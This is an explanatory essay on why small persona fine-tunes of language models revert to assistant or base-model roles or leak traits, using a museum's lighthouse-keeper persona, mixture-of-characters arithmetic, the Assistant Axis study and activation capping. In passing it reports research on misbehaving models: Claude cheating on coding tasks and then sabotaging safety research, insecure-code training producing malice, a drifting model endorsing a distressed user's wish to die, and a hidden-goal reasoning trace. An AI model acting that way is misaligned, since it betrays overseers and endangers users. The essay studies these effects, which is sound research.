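# Why small persona fine-tunes revert to base-model role priors, and how to control it

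## What a persona fine-tune is, and what a model can revert to

A large language model is a program that continues text. A persona fine-tune is a short extra round of training that makes it continue text as one particular character. A persona is any consistent pattern of behaviour that a reader could describe as one character or trait, such as a pirate, a patient tutor or a habit of sarcasm. Companies fine-tune personas to give a product its voice, and researchers do it to study how a model's character forms and how stable it is. The training set is often only a few hundred or a few thousand examples, while the model's earlier training used trillions of words. With so little extra training, the persona may not last, and the model may go back to its old behaviour as soon as the conversation stops looking like the examples.

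Suppose a museum wants a language model to answer visitors' questions as an 1890s lighthouse keeper. The staff write 500 training exchanges in which the keeper answers visitors' questions about lamp oil, fog and the supply boat. They put the same few lines of instructions above every exchange. They want the model to play the keeper whenever those lines are present and at no other time, because it also drafts letters to donors and tells people where to park.

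In *reversion*, the trained persona weakens and the model behaves as it did before the fine-tune. For example, when a visitor asks the lighthouse keeper for a letter instead of a chat reply, the model may answer as a polite AI assistant that knows some facts about lighthouses. In *leakage*, the persona, or part of it, appears where nobody intended it, as when parking advice mentions where to tie up a horse. The persona can also come with traits that nobody requested, such as 1890s views on who should vote. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and then said the United States had 38 states. The same fine-tune can have all three problems in different contexts.

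### Base models, instruct models and prompts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. To produce a sentence, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the probabilities fit an enormous collection of text. A *base model* has had only this training and has no settled voice. Šekrst (2026) points out in *Who Put the I in AI?* that a base model may continue a question with another question, since questions often follow questions in the text it learned from.

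An *instruct model* is a base model that its developers have trained further, on example dialogues, to act as a helpful assistant. The dialogues are in a chat template, a format that uses special markers to show whose turn it is. A *system prompt* is text at the top of the conversation that sets the role and the rules, such as the museum's few lines. It usually comes from the operator rather than the user. A model's *default persona* is the character it shows when no prompt specifies another. In an instruct model, that is the assistant.

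It takes surprisingly little text to train a model to speak as an assistant by default. Šekrst studied OLMo 2 1B, a small open model with published versions from each stage of training. After pretraining on four trillion tokens, the base model spoke in the first person as an AI in 1.8% of its continuations. After further training on about 0.65 billion tokens of curated dialogue, roughly six thousand times less text, it did so in 31.1%.

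The museum could skip training and only prompt. Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, grants that prompting gets "shockingly far" but calls the result "not stable", and ranks it below steering and training the character into the weights. Steering adds a direction to the model's internal activations while it runs. A direction associated with a character or trait is called a *persona vector*. When a prompted character slips, it shows how strong the default is, but it is only indirect evidence of how a trained character would fare.

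### What the training optimises

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning: show the model a prompt, and raise the probability of the response that the trainers wrote. With *n* examples, the quantity to minimise, in the form that Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, give it, is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ln P_\theta(r_j \mid q_j)$$

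where *q*ⱼ is one of the prompts, *r*ⱼ is the response that the trainers wrote for it, and θ stands for the weights. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives the keeper's next word a probability of 1%, that word adds 4.6 to the loss; at 50% it adds 0.7. Gradient descent then moves every trainable weight a small step in whichever direction lowers the total, over and over.

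Every term in that sum depends on one of the museum's own prompts, and none of them involves donor letters. The loss is therefore the same whether the letters read exactly as before after training or like a ship's log. Any change in them is a side effect of changing weights that all contexts share. Reversion and leakage both occur in contexts like this, which the loss doesn't measure.

The museum's job is a *narrow fine-tune*, which is further training on a small dataset that covers one behaviour, topic or format. Its fixed opening lines are the *training prefix*. Prompts like those in the dataset are *in-domain*, and all others are *out-of-domain*. *Narrowness* is the rate of a behaviour under its training prefix minus its average rate under other prefixes. If the keeper appears in 80% of answers under the museum's lines and 5% under other prefixes, narrowness is 75 percentage points. Narrowness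 is zero if the keeper appears in 80% of answers under every prefix, but also if the keeper never appears, so it should be reported with both rates.

The fine-tune can leave the original weights unchanged. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix *W* and learns a small addition to it, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are long thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the thin dimension) of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the 16.8 million it freezes. The addition still applies to every input, including donor letters, so LoRA does not confine the keeper to the museum.

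To measure how far a fine-tune has moved a model, researchers compare output probabilities before and after. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence of a distribution *P* from a reference *Q*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a sentence about lighting a room can continue only with "oil" or "electricity". The original model gives these words probabilities of 10% and 90%, and the fine-tuned model gives them 80% and 20%. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It would be zero if fine-tuning had not changed the probabilities. Swapping the two models in the formula gives about 1.15 nats, so the order matters.

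A *KL penalty* adds this quantity to the loss, which penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model. The museum would want to apply the penalty to the donor letters and not to the keeper's chats. *Replay* addresses the same problem through the data, by training on ordinary text, or on the original model's own answers, alongside the new examples.

### Where a model goes when the persona fades

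The usual short description of reversion is that the model returns to its base-model priors. That runs together several different destinations.

A fine-tuned instruct model usually reverts to the assistant, and often it keeps some of the assistant's behavior even while it speaks in the new persona. Lambert shows versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fine-tuned to be sarcastic, caring, casual, protective or poetic. Asked where to buy steroids, they all decline in the style of their personas, so the poetic one refuses with an image of rivers carving stone. Prompted characters also show how strong this default is. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen 3 32B, given a system prompt casting it as a debugger and then asked its name, replied that it was Qwen, a large language model.

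A fine-tuned base model falls back on whatever speaker web text makes likely in that context, such as a fundraiser in a donor letter or a hobbyist on a forum, because it has no trained assistant to return to. Lu and colleagues gave two base models the opening "My job is to" and categorized the continuations. The speakers had human purposes, including therapy, consulting and religious callings, and the proportions shifted when the researchers steered the models.

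The line between these two cases blurs once the chat format goes. Šekrst fed OLMo's three post-trained versions plain text without their chat template, and first-person AI talk dropped from between 31% and 34% to between 5% and 7%. Marks and colleagues report the same sort of thing in a far larger system. Given a request for a poem about cats with no chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 carried on as if the request sat inside a programmer's notebook file, and produced the rest of the file. So a keeper trained into an instruct model might give way to the assistant in a chat window and to anonymous web text in a raw document. Even inside the template the assistant has holes. When Šekrst asked the finished OLMo model to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 attempts, with riverside walks and birdsong. (At one billion parameters this is a tiny model, and Šekrst leaves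 open whether a heavily trained commercial assistant would do likewise.)

A base model given a narrow fine-tune can also "revert" to a helpful assistant, even though nobody trained it to be one. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Llama-2-7B on 571 poems in a chat format and nothing else. When asked for something other than a poem, the model mostly just answered the request. An AI judge compared its responses with those of a properly instruction-tuned version of the same model, and the poetry model won 22.9% of the time, against 2.4% for the untouched base model. Training on maths problems, recipes or short Python programs had a similar effect. Training on the poems also raised OLMo-7B's win rate from 4.7% to 21.9%, although its developers had not deliberately included instruction data in the pretraining text. This is evidence against the objection that the effect may depend on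 such data.

In the same experiments, the style of the training data also leaked into answers to unrelated questions. The maths-tuned model answered these questions sensibly but ended with four hash signs and a whole number, as its training solutions did. A model tuned on chess games answered nearly everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues guess that this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways. If so, how far a style spreads may depend on how predictable its first few tokens are.

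### The mixture picture

One way to hold all this together is to treat the model's output as a blend of speakers:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid \text{context}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid c, \text{context})$$

The sum runs over characters *c*, weighting the answers each would give by how likely that character is to be the one speaking. Before any fine-tune, that likelihood is the *role prior*. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) write the formula for base models in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, with an integral over the author's hidden states, such as emotions, beliefs and goals. The justification is that pretraining minimises the KL divergence between the text collection and the model, and all kinds of people wrote the collection. They argue that in instruct models, the personality part of the hidden state hardly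 depends on context any more, because post-training aims at a single voice.

A role prior has a measurable effect. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports a model's surprisal (negative log probability) on text in the voice of a role that its prompt doesn't mention. Surprisal is high on the opening tokens, then falls over the next several dozen towards the level of a model whose prompt does mention the role. The paper speculates that the evidence gradually outweighs a prior in favour of the assistant.

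With only two candidates, the keeper and everyone else, the arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, because evidence then adds. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) built an additive model of this kind and tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with and without steering, using up to 128 in-prompt examples of a persona's answers, such as a narcissist's. The additive model's predictions for held-out cases correlated with the real probabilities at 0.98, averaged over five personas. This strongly supports the arithmetic under prompting and steering, but the paper did not test it on fine-tuning.

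In a hypothetical example, the odds of the keeper speaking before training are 1 to 100 in any context, a log-odds of −4.6. The fine-tune adds 6 nats to the log-odds in chat, where all its examples were, and 2 in an email.

| Context | Log-odds before | Training adds | Log-odds after | Odds after | Keeper appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −4.6 | 6 | 1.4 | 4 to 1 | about 80% |
| Email | −4.6 | 2 | −2.6 | 1 to 13.5 | about 7% |

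The training made the keeper seven times as common in emails as before, but its prior odds there were so low that, even after a gain of 2 nats, anyone reading the emails would report that the persona had reverted. Experiments with trained characters do find a drop in emails. If the museum had picked a character with prior odds of 1 to 2 in emails, the same 2 nats would have raised its probability to 79%. If the fine-tune had added its full 6 nats everywhere, the keeper's voice would appear in four out of five emails to donors.

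The rates at which a persona appears in different contexts may be related in a fairly regular way. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned instruct models on personas and compared in-domain with out-of-domain rates. When training updated the whole model, the two rates often fell along a straight line on a probit scale, which stretches out values near 0% and 100% much as log-odds do.

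### Where the picture is only an analogy

Gradient descent does not perform this Bayesian calculation. In the mixture formula, evidence changes how likely each character is to be speaking but leaves the characters themselves unchanged. Training changes weights that all the characters share, so it can alter the keeper, the assistant and what either of them knows about lamp oil. A Bayesian calculation also counts each piece of evidence once, whereas a fine-tune can pass over the same 500 exchanges ten times, with a chosen step size. The "6 nats" describes the outcome of training, and nobody could have calculated it from the dataset alone. *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* (2026) models the two processes separately, treating prompting as approximate Bayesian inference and fine-tuning as a change of parameters with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained ones.

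In Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, post-training picks out and refines a character the model already has. They also consider the stricter view that fine-tuning is simply conditioning on evidence, and find it somewhat too strong. In one of their tests, a user writes that a coin flip will choose between a pleasant probability puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water, and the text stops just before the result. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the *user's* message, it wrote the outcome that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many such pairs, its pretrained version typically stayed near 50/50. A different belief about the assistant's character shouldn't change how a coin lands, so the training had changed something besides which character the model plays.

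The steroid answers are also hard to explain with a mixture in which the model is the poet on some occasions and the assistant on others, because a poetic refusal is both in one sentence. Adding a "poet who refuses" to the list of characters would make the formula fit, but if we add a character to fit each new result, the list no longer predicts any of them.

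## The characters a model already holds before fine-tuning

A list of characters can predict a model's answers only if it is derived from something other than the answers it has to explain. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues tried to derive one from the internal activations of three instruct models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They prompted the models to play each character and did not fine-tune them, so the results describe what a persona fine-tune starts from.

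### Mapping 275 roles

With help from Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers drew up 275 roles, from gamer and consultant to ghost, oracle and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work. The model answered every question under each of a role's five prompts, giving 1,200 answers per role. The researchers also collected 1,200 answers from the default persona, using prompts like "Respond as yourself" or no system prompt.

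Another language model then judged how fully each answer played the role. It graded an answer as fully role-playing if the model never mentioned being an AI, and as somewhat role-playing if the model still called itself an AI but showed some of the role's attributes. The researchers discarded the rest. They treated the two grades separately, so one role could yield two vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463 role vectors in total.

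As a model processes a token, each layer adds to the values in a list of several thousand numbers called the residual stream. Lu and colleagues computed each role vector by recording this list at a middle layer and averaging it over all the tokens in that role's answers. Every role answered the same questions, so comparing two roles largely cancels out the subject matter and leaves mostly the manner of answering.

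To see how the roles differ, they used principal component analysis. This subtracts the mean of all the role vectors, finds the direction along which the vectors spread out most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. The first four of these directions, or components, account for 70% of the variance among roles in Gemma, compared with eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The same number of random vectors in a space this size would need more than 200 components to reach 70%.

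The 70% refers only to differences between averages, though. On 18,777 answers from ordinary chats, the components of this persona space explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. Most of the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the answers. Lu and colleagues also suspect that their list of roles misses some dimensions.

If characters differ along so few directions, then fine-tuning a model towards one character probably pushes it towards that character's neighbours too. For the museum, training on a lighthouse keeper would also make hermits and sailors more likely. The study didn't test this, but it is one way a persona fine-tune could add traits nobody requested.

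### Where the assistant sits

The first component is nearly the same in all three models, with role loadings that correlate above 0.92 between every pair. It runs from bards, ghosts and leviathans to reviewers, evaluators and consultants. Later components are less similar across models. The second runs from hives and swarms to teenagers and procrastinators in Qwen and Llama, but from chefs and bartenders to theorists and synthesizers in Gemma.

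The default assistant is at the far end of the first component, next to the consultants. On a scale where the two most extreme roles mark 0 and 1, it lies within 0.03 of the edge on that component and at least 0.27 from either edge on each of the next nine. The generalist is among the roles closest to it in all three models. These positions loosely fit an argument that the blogger nostalgebraist made in 2025. As *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises it, post-training never coherently defines the assistant, and the model fills in an underspecified fictional character with patterns from its training data.

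Lu and colleagues then defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average activation of the default persona minus the average of the *R* fully role-playing vectors:

$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} v_r$$

At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component is above 0.71 in each model (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). They recommend this definition over the component itself because a model's roles may not differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant. In Llama 3.1 70B, a predecessor of one of their three models, the default persona was not at either end of the first component.

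Steering along the axis changes which character the model plays. Qwen, cast as a debugger, gave its name as Qwen before steering. After the researchers steered it away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Even among instruct models, no single character replaces the assistant. Qwen mostly invented human biographies, Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama did both equally often. Under the strongest steering, Llama and Gemma both shifted to mystical, theatrical prose.

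A model playing a prompted character also keeps much of its assistant persona. *Many Are My Names* (2026) studied this with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the features for the assistant's own traits and identity were active 74.2% of the time on average in default answers and 56.4% of the time when the model role-played someone else. They were absent when the model wrote a story about a character. The poetic refusals to sell steroids fit this overlap better than they fit a mixture of wholly separate speakers, although they came from fine-tuned models and this result came from prompted ones.

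### How much of this comes from pretraining

The base version of Gemma 2 27B has a map of roles similar to the instruct model's, which suggests that assistant training did not create it. Lu and colleagues fed the base model the answers that the instruct model had written in its various roles, recorded the base model's activations and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the instruct model, and the assistant's answers again fell at one end of the first component.

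However, both models were given the same text, which the instruct model had written. The result shows that the base model already distinguishes a consultant's prose from a bard's in nearly the same way as the instruct model. It doesn't show whether the base model would produce the same characters, or how often, so the role prior in the mixture formula remains unmeasured.

The experiment in which base models continued "My job is to" is closer to a test of behaviour. The researchers steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with the axis from their instruct versions. When they steered towards the assistant end, more of the speakers were therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and fewer described a religious or spiritual purpose. After "I would describe myself as", more of them claimed to be friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant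 inherits mainly from helpful human characters and picks up other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training. These results are good evidence that the axis means something in a base model, but weaker evidence that it is important there, because the researchers took it from the instruct model.

Two other studies avoid that problem by starting from the base model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for character traits from checkpoints saved during pretraining and used them to steer the finished, post-trained model. Even directions from early in pretraining worked. According to the paper, post-training only changes how strongly the traits are expressed, and it weakens them mainly during direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) trained small classifiers to read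 emotion from a model's activations, and the classifiers did as well on base models as on instruct models. Alignment training had rearranged the geometry of these representations, but the base models already encoded emotion.

The model very likely already has everything it needs to portray an 1890s lighthouse keeper, so the museum's 500 examples don't have to build the character. But the fine-tune leaves all the other characters in place, and can at most make them less likely to appear.

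### Which messages move a model off the assistant

Lu and colleagues next tested how firmly an instruct model stays in its default position when nobody is deliberately trying to move it. They had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play users in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion of AI. For each kind, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with no system prompt and projected each reply onto the Assistant Axis.

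All three models stayed near the assistant persona in coding conversations and mostly did so in writing conversations. Gemma moved somewhat in the latter, probably because users asked for particular creative voices. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three drifted far from the assistant persona, regardless of which model played the user. Some of this drift led to harmful responses, including one conversation in which Llama came to endorse a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

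The regression results suggest that a reply's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message, rather than sliding slowly from the previous reply's position as the word "drift" implies. The researchers turned each of 15,000 user messages per model into a numerical summary of its meaning and used it to predict where the next reply would fall on the axis. The message alone explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in position, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply.

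The second figure mostly follows from the first. If a reply's position depended only on the latest message, the replies in a conversation entirely about grief would all fall in roughly the same place, and the small differences between them would be mostly noise that no message could predict. A model that seems to drift may therefore be responding only to the latest message in a conversation whose content has changed. The evidence can't fully separate this from actual drift, since users write their messages in reply to the model.

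Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations, edits or practical instructions kept the models at the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own nature, and requests for a specific authorial voice moved them away. Donor letters and parking directions are bounded tasks, so requests for them should bring a persona-trained model back to the assistant.

In one of the study's conversations, this happened to a prompted character. The opening message gave Qwen the role of an information broker who arranges insider trading, and Qwen's position on the axis fell. It stayed low while the user asked about the broker's background. Then the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the position rose back into the assistant's range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the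 reruns, although it had answered the earlier unethical questions every time.

Earlier work had found a different reason for prompted characters to fade. Li and colleagues (2024) reported significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself, and traced it to the model paying less attention to its system prompt as the conversation grew. Training might well help with that, since a trained character is stored in the weights and doesn't depend on attention to a prompt, but it offers no obvious protection against a message that calls for the assistant.

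### Activation capping and what it costs

Lu and colleagues also tested a way to hold a model near the assistant while it runs. *Activation capping* leaves the model alone as long as its position on the axis is normal, and pushes it back when it falls too low. At each chosen layer, the method replaces the activation *h* as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

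Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position of the activation *h* along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and the position becomes 5. The part of *h* at right angles to the axis doesn't change.

They set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their recorded answers and capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They tested capping on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. Across the study's three models, such prompts had produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the requests without a persona. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%.

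Capping barely lowered scores on four benchmarks, which test instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU Pro), school mathematics (GSM8k) and emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench), and a few settings raised some scores slightly. But the researchers chose the layers and threshold by comparing these same scores across many combinations, so the true loss in capability is probably a little larger. None of the four benchmarks tests whether the model can still write in an unusual voice or stay in a role, the ability one would most expect capping to damage.

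For a persona fine-tune, capping would be useful mainly against leakage. The museum could switch it on for donor letters and off for visitors. Replacing the minimum in the formula with a maximum turns the floor into a ceiling, which would keep the model out of the assistant's region during visitor chats. But that wouldn't produce a lighthouse keeper, because the axis measures only how far the model is from the assistant, not which character it has moved toward. Prompted angels and demons lie about equally far along it, yet the demons gave more harmful answers to the questions that followed. The study did not include a test of capping on a fine-tuned character.

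### The persona selection model

A month after this study, Marks and colleagues put forward a theory to explain such results. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a language model a distribution over characters, including many hypotheses about what the "Assistant" in a dialogue is like. Post-training then supplies evidence. Each training example consists of an input *x* and a response *y*, and it favours the hypotheses under which the assistant would have given that response:

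$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c) \times P(y \mid x, c)$$

Fine-tuning leaves a distribution over characters, which the prompt and the conversation can narrow further. The theory therefore doesn't require the assistant to be one coherent character in every context.

Some arguments for it concern generalisation. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, an example of emergent misalignment. These side effects went away when the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating. In the formula, a request changes *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*). Suppose a subversive character is 20 times as likely as a conscientious one to cheat unasked. An unrequested cheat then multiplies the odds in favour of the subversive character by 20. If the prompt asks for a cheat, both characters will probably cheat, so the odds hardly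 change.

Other evidence comes from behaviour that nobody would have trained on purpose. Claude told Anthropic employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, the stock goal of rogue AIs in thought experiments and fiction. It is hard to imagine what in its post-training could have rewarded that goal.

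The third body of evidence comes from models' internal representations and includes Lu and colleagues' axis. Marks and colleagues also cite features that respond both to the assistant's situation and to characters in stories, such as one in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when either the assistant or a fictional character faces an ethical dilemma. They caution that representations left over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, in which case the evidence would overstate how much a model reuses from pretraining.

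Some behaviour fits this theory poorly because it isn't humanlike. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered no, and then apologised and said yes. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failing. That may be right, but if any behaviour that isn't humanlike can be explained as a failed attempt to portray a character, no such behaviour can count as evidence against the theory.

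One large open question is how complete the theory is. At one extreme, the model is an alien agent that has its own goals and merely plays the assistant. At the other, it is a neutral simulator, and only its characters have goals. In between, post-training might build a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks. For example, a model trained to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics could learn to play a knowledgeable character who lies, or it could switch, for that topic, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The same training data could produce either model, and their answers would look alike, but only the first would have learned to portray a liar.

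The other open question is whether the theory will still hold as post-training gets longer, since a model then has more opportunity to learn things that no character in its pretraining data could supply. Developers greatly scaled up post-training in 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not notice the theory becoming less useful, but they call this an intuition.

### Could the evidence have gone the other way?

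A commenter in the online discussion of the theory argued that a null result would have supported it just as well. The commenter's example was the original demonstration of emergent misalignment, in which models trained on insecure code expressed malice in unrelated conversations. Most people who write insecure code are careless or badly taught, and very few are malicious, so if the models had stayed friendly, a defender could have said that the theory predicted this. The commenter wanted surprising predictions made in advance.

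One of the theory's authors replied that the training examples did not look like ordinary carelessness. The author estimated that about a sixth of them contained an unrequested command that gives every user of a computer full access to a file. The commenter answered that careless programmers do this all the time. The author also argued that the models should be compared with the same model before training, and that malice is still rare in them but more common than before.

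Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 programmers could have written a piece of code. Of these, 989 are conscientious, 10 are careless and 1 is malicious, and only the careless and malicious ones leave unexplained security holes. Thousands of insecure examples rule out the conscientious programmers. The other two types fit the data equally well, so their ratio stays at 10 to 1, and the malicious share rises from 0.1% to about 9%. The author is right that the share of malice must rise, and the commenter is right that base rates determine how far. Nobody has measured those rates, so the theory predicts the direction of the change but not its size.

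The author also pointed to the model trained on archaic bird names, where a null result would have been much harder to explain away, and the commenter conceded that this case was "harder to spin". But the author conceded that if the insecure code had produced no malice, that would not have been strong evidence against the theory. A positive result can be strong evidence for a theory even when a null result would be only weak evidence against it. If emergent misalignment had a 50% chance under the theory and a 5% chance under its rivals, then observing it favours the theory by 10 to 1, while not observing it would have favoured the rivals by only 95 to 50, or about 2 to 1. The author did not resolve the commenter's complaint that nobody wrote down the 50% beforehand, and could say only that the result had changed the minds of several sceptics at the time, including the author.

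Later work has begun to test this theory more directly. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) points out that if post-training only selects and refines what pretraining taught, a base model should account for much of what its post-trained version does, or all of it on the strictest reading. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added text to the pretraining data that taught the model an assistant persona with a written constitution. The researchers then removed every example that cited certain articles of that constitution from the post-training data. The finished chat assistant cited those articles anyway, so it had learned the values in pretraining, as the theory implies.

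In the same experiments, however, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell only when the post-training data matched the persona from pretraining. The model has to associate the character it is learning to play with the one it already knows, which the paper calls *persona binding*. If a museum trains its lighthouse keeper in a format far from anything lighthouse keepers wrote or said, its 500 examples may likewise fail to connect to a suitable character already in the model.

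## What the model adds when training says little about the character

Even if the museum's 500 exchanges connect to a lighthouse keeper character the model has already learned, they describe only a small part of him. They cover lamp oil, fog and the supply boat, but not his religion, his politics or whether he has children. If a visitor asks about these, the model will still give an answer, but one that nobody at the museum chose. A *filled-in trait* is one that the fine-tuned model shows even though it was absent from both the training data and the original model's behavior.

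### Removing the assistant without naming a replacement

*What am I, if not an AI?*, an experiment posted online in May 2026, is an extreme case because the training ruled out one character and named no other. The experimenter rewarded two instruct models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for not describing themselves as AI. Describing themselves as AI is a strong default for instruct models. Diep (2025) found that they did so in 99.8% of neutral conversations, although they could invent a human career when a prompt cast them as a professional.

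The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a judge scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that beat their group's average. The experimenter used about 200 prompts about identity and a LoRA of rank 256. On a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that rank means about 2.1 million trainable numbers, or 12.5% of the frozen ones. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, gave each answer three scores from 0 to 100, which made up the reward:

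$$R = 0.60\,s_{\text{not AI}} + 0.20\,s_{\text{engagement}} + 0.20\,s_{\text{coherence}}$$

The first score is high when the answer avoids presenting the speaker as an AI, the second when it engages with the question, and the third when it describes a coherent identity.

After training, Mistral nearly always described the same person: Maria, a Catholic who was usually an immigrant to the United States or the child of immigrants. With more random sampling, her name could change to Jennifer, Sarah or Roxana, and her country of origin sometimes changed too, but she remained Catholic. Llama described someone new each time, almost always an outdoorsy, working-class American. But when asked about an ordinary day, it consistently answered as a park ranger called Emily.

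The character also changed with the question. When the experimenter asked what it was if not human, Mistral always answered that it was a house cat, while Llama named various wild animals. When asked what sort of artificial being it was, if not an AI, Mistral rejected the premise and answered that it was Maria, while Llama answered that it was a cyborg and told a story about how it got its implant.

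The mixture formula offers a simple explanation. If training removes the assistant and leaves all other characters in proportion, each one's probability becomes

$$P(c \mid \text{not assistant}) = \frac{P(c)}{1 - P(\text{assistant})}$$

Suppose the assistant has a probability of 99.8% and the park ranger 0.05%. If training removes the assistant, the ranger's share rises to 25%, even though the training contained nothing about rangers. In the discussion of the experiment, a commenter reported that Talkie, a model whose training text is too old-fashioned to give it a concept of AI, calls itself a lawyer or a physician. This fits the idea that the replacement comes from the pretraining text, but the test was informal.

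### Would another run produce Maria?

The experimenter trained each model only once, so Mistral may have settled on Maria by luck. Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers a model produces, so a character who happens to appear early and scores well will appear more often and be rewarded more.

A single fine-tuning result may not repeat. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) took cases in which a trait had grown stronger over repeated supervised fine-tuning and reran the later training with new random seeds. The growth recurred in none of ten reruns in one case and in five of ten in another. The researchers had chosen these cases because the trait had grown, which makes failures to repeat more likely. Posted experiments have a similar selection problem, because people tend to post about an experiment when it has produced a character like Maria.

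The judge's engagement score is a separate problem. It carries only a fifth of the weight, but GRPO compares answers within a group. Once every answer in a group denies being an AI, they all get the same 60 points for that, and only engagement and coherence can separate them. If "I'm a plumber" scores 20 for engagement and Maria's life story scores 90, engagement alone puts the life story 14 points ahead. The experimenter agreed that the engagement score partly explains why the answers read like autobiography, and had added it because earlier versions of the training led to flat denials and evasions.

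Models can also make up life stories without this reward. *alignment fine tuning is character writing* collects personal details that Claude made up, including a Japanese wife and an Italian-American background. So the judge probably didn't create the tendency to invent a human life, though it may well have strengthened it and may have rewarded some invented lives more than others.

A better experiment would train each model with several random seeds and use a judge that only passes or fails each answer. One commenter proposed giving a point to any coherent answer that doesn't claim to come from an AI. The experimenter doubted that this would work, presumably because flat denials would also pass, but the judge could also require the answer to name who or what is speaking. The plumber would then score the same as Maria. If Maria still appeared in most runs, she would very likely be the character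 Mistral falls back on without the assistant. If she appeared repeatedly under the old scoring but not the new, she would reflect the judge's preferences. If every run produced a different character, Mistral had many available and training selected one by chance.

### Whose opinions are these?

The experimenter also put 40 questions to both models before and after training: 35 on political and social topics such as immigration, guns, religion and labour, and five factual controls. GPT-5.4-mini rated each answer's political leaning from 1 (conservative) to 5 (progressive) and, separately, the answer's certainty. The original models mostly avoided taking a position, but the fine-tuned models answered directly in every category and moved towards the progressive end on most topics.

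The idea that the models adopted their new characters' politics fits Llama badly, because its characters were mostly rural, working-class Americans, who should have pulled at least some of its answers in a conservative direction. A commenter suggested instead that the models already had these leanings and that training removed the assistant's neutrality. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) cites earlier research showing that language models tend to lean left. An evasive answer probably scores near the middle of the scale, so a model that only stopped evading would appear to have changed its views. The experimenter could check this by making the original models choose between two stated positions. If they chose the progressive one, then training revealed a leaning they already had.

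### Archaic bird names

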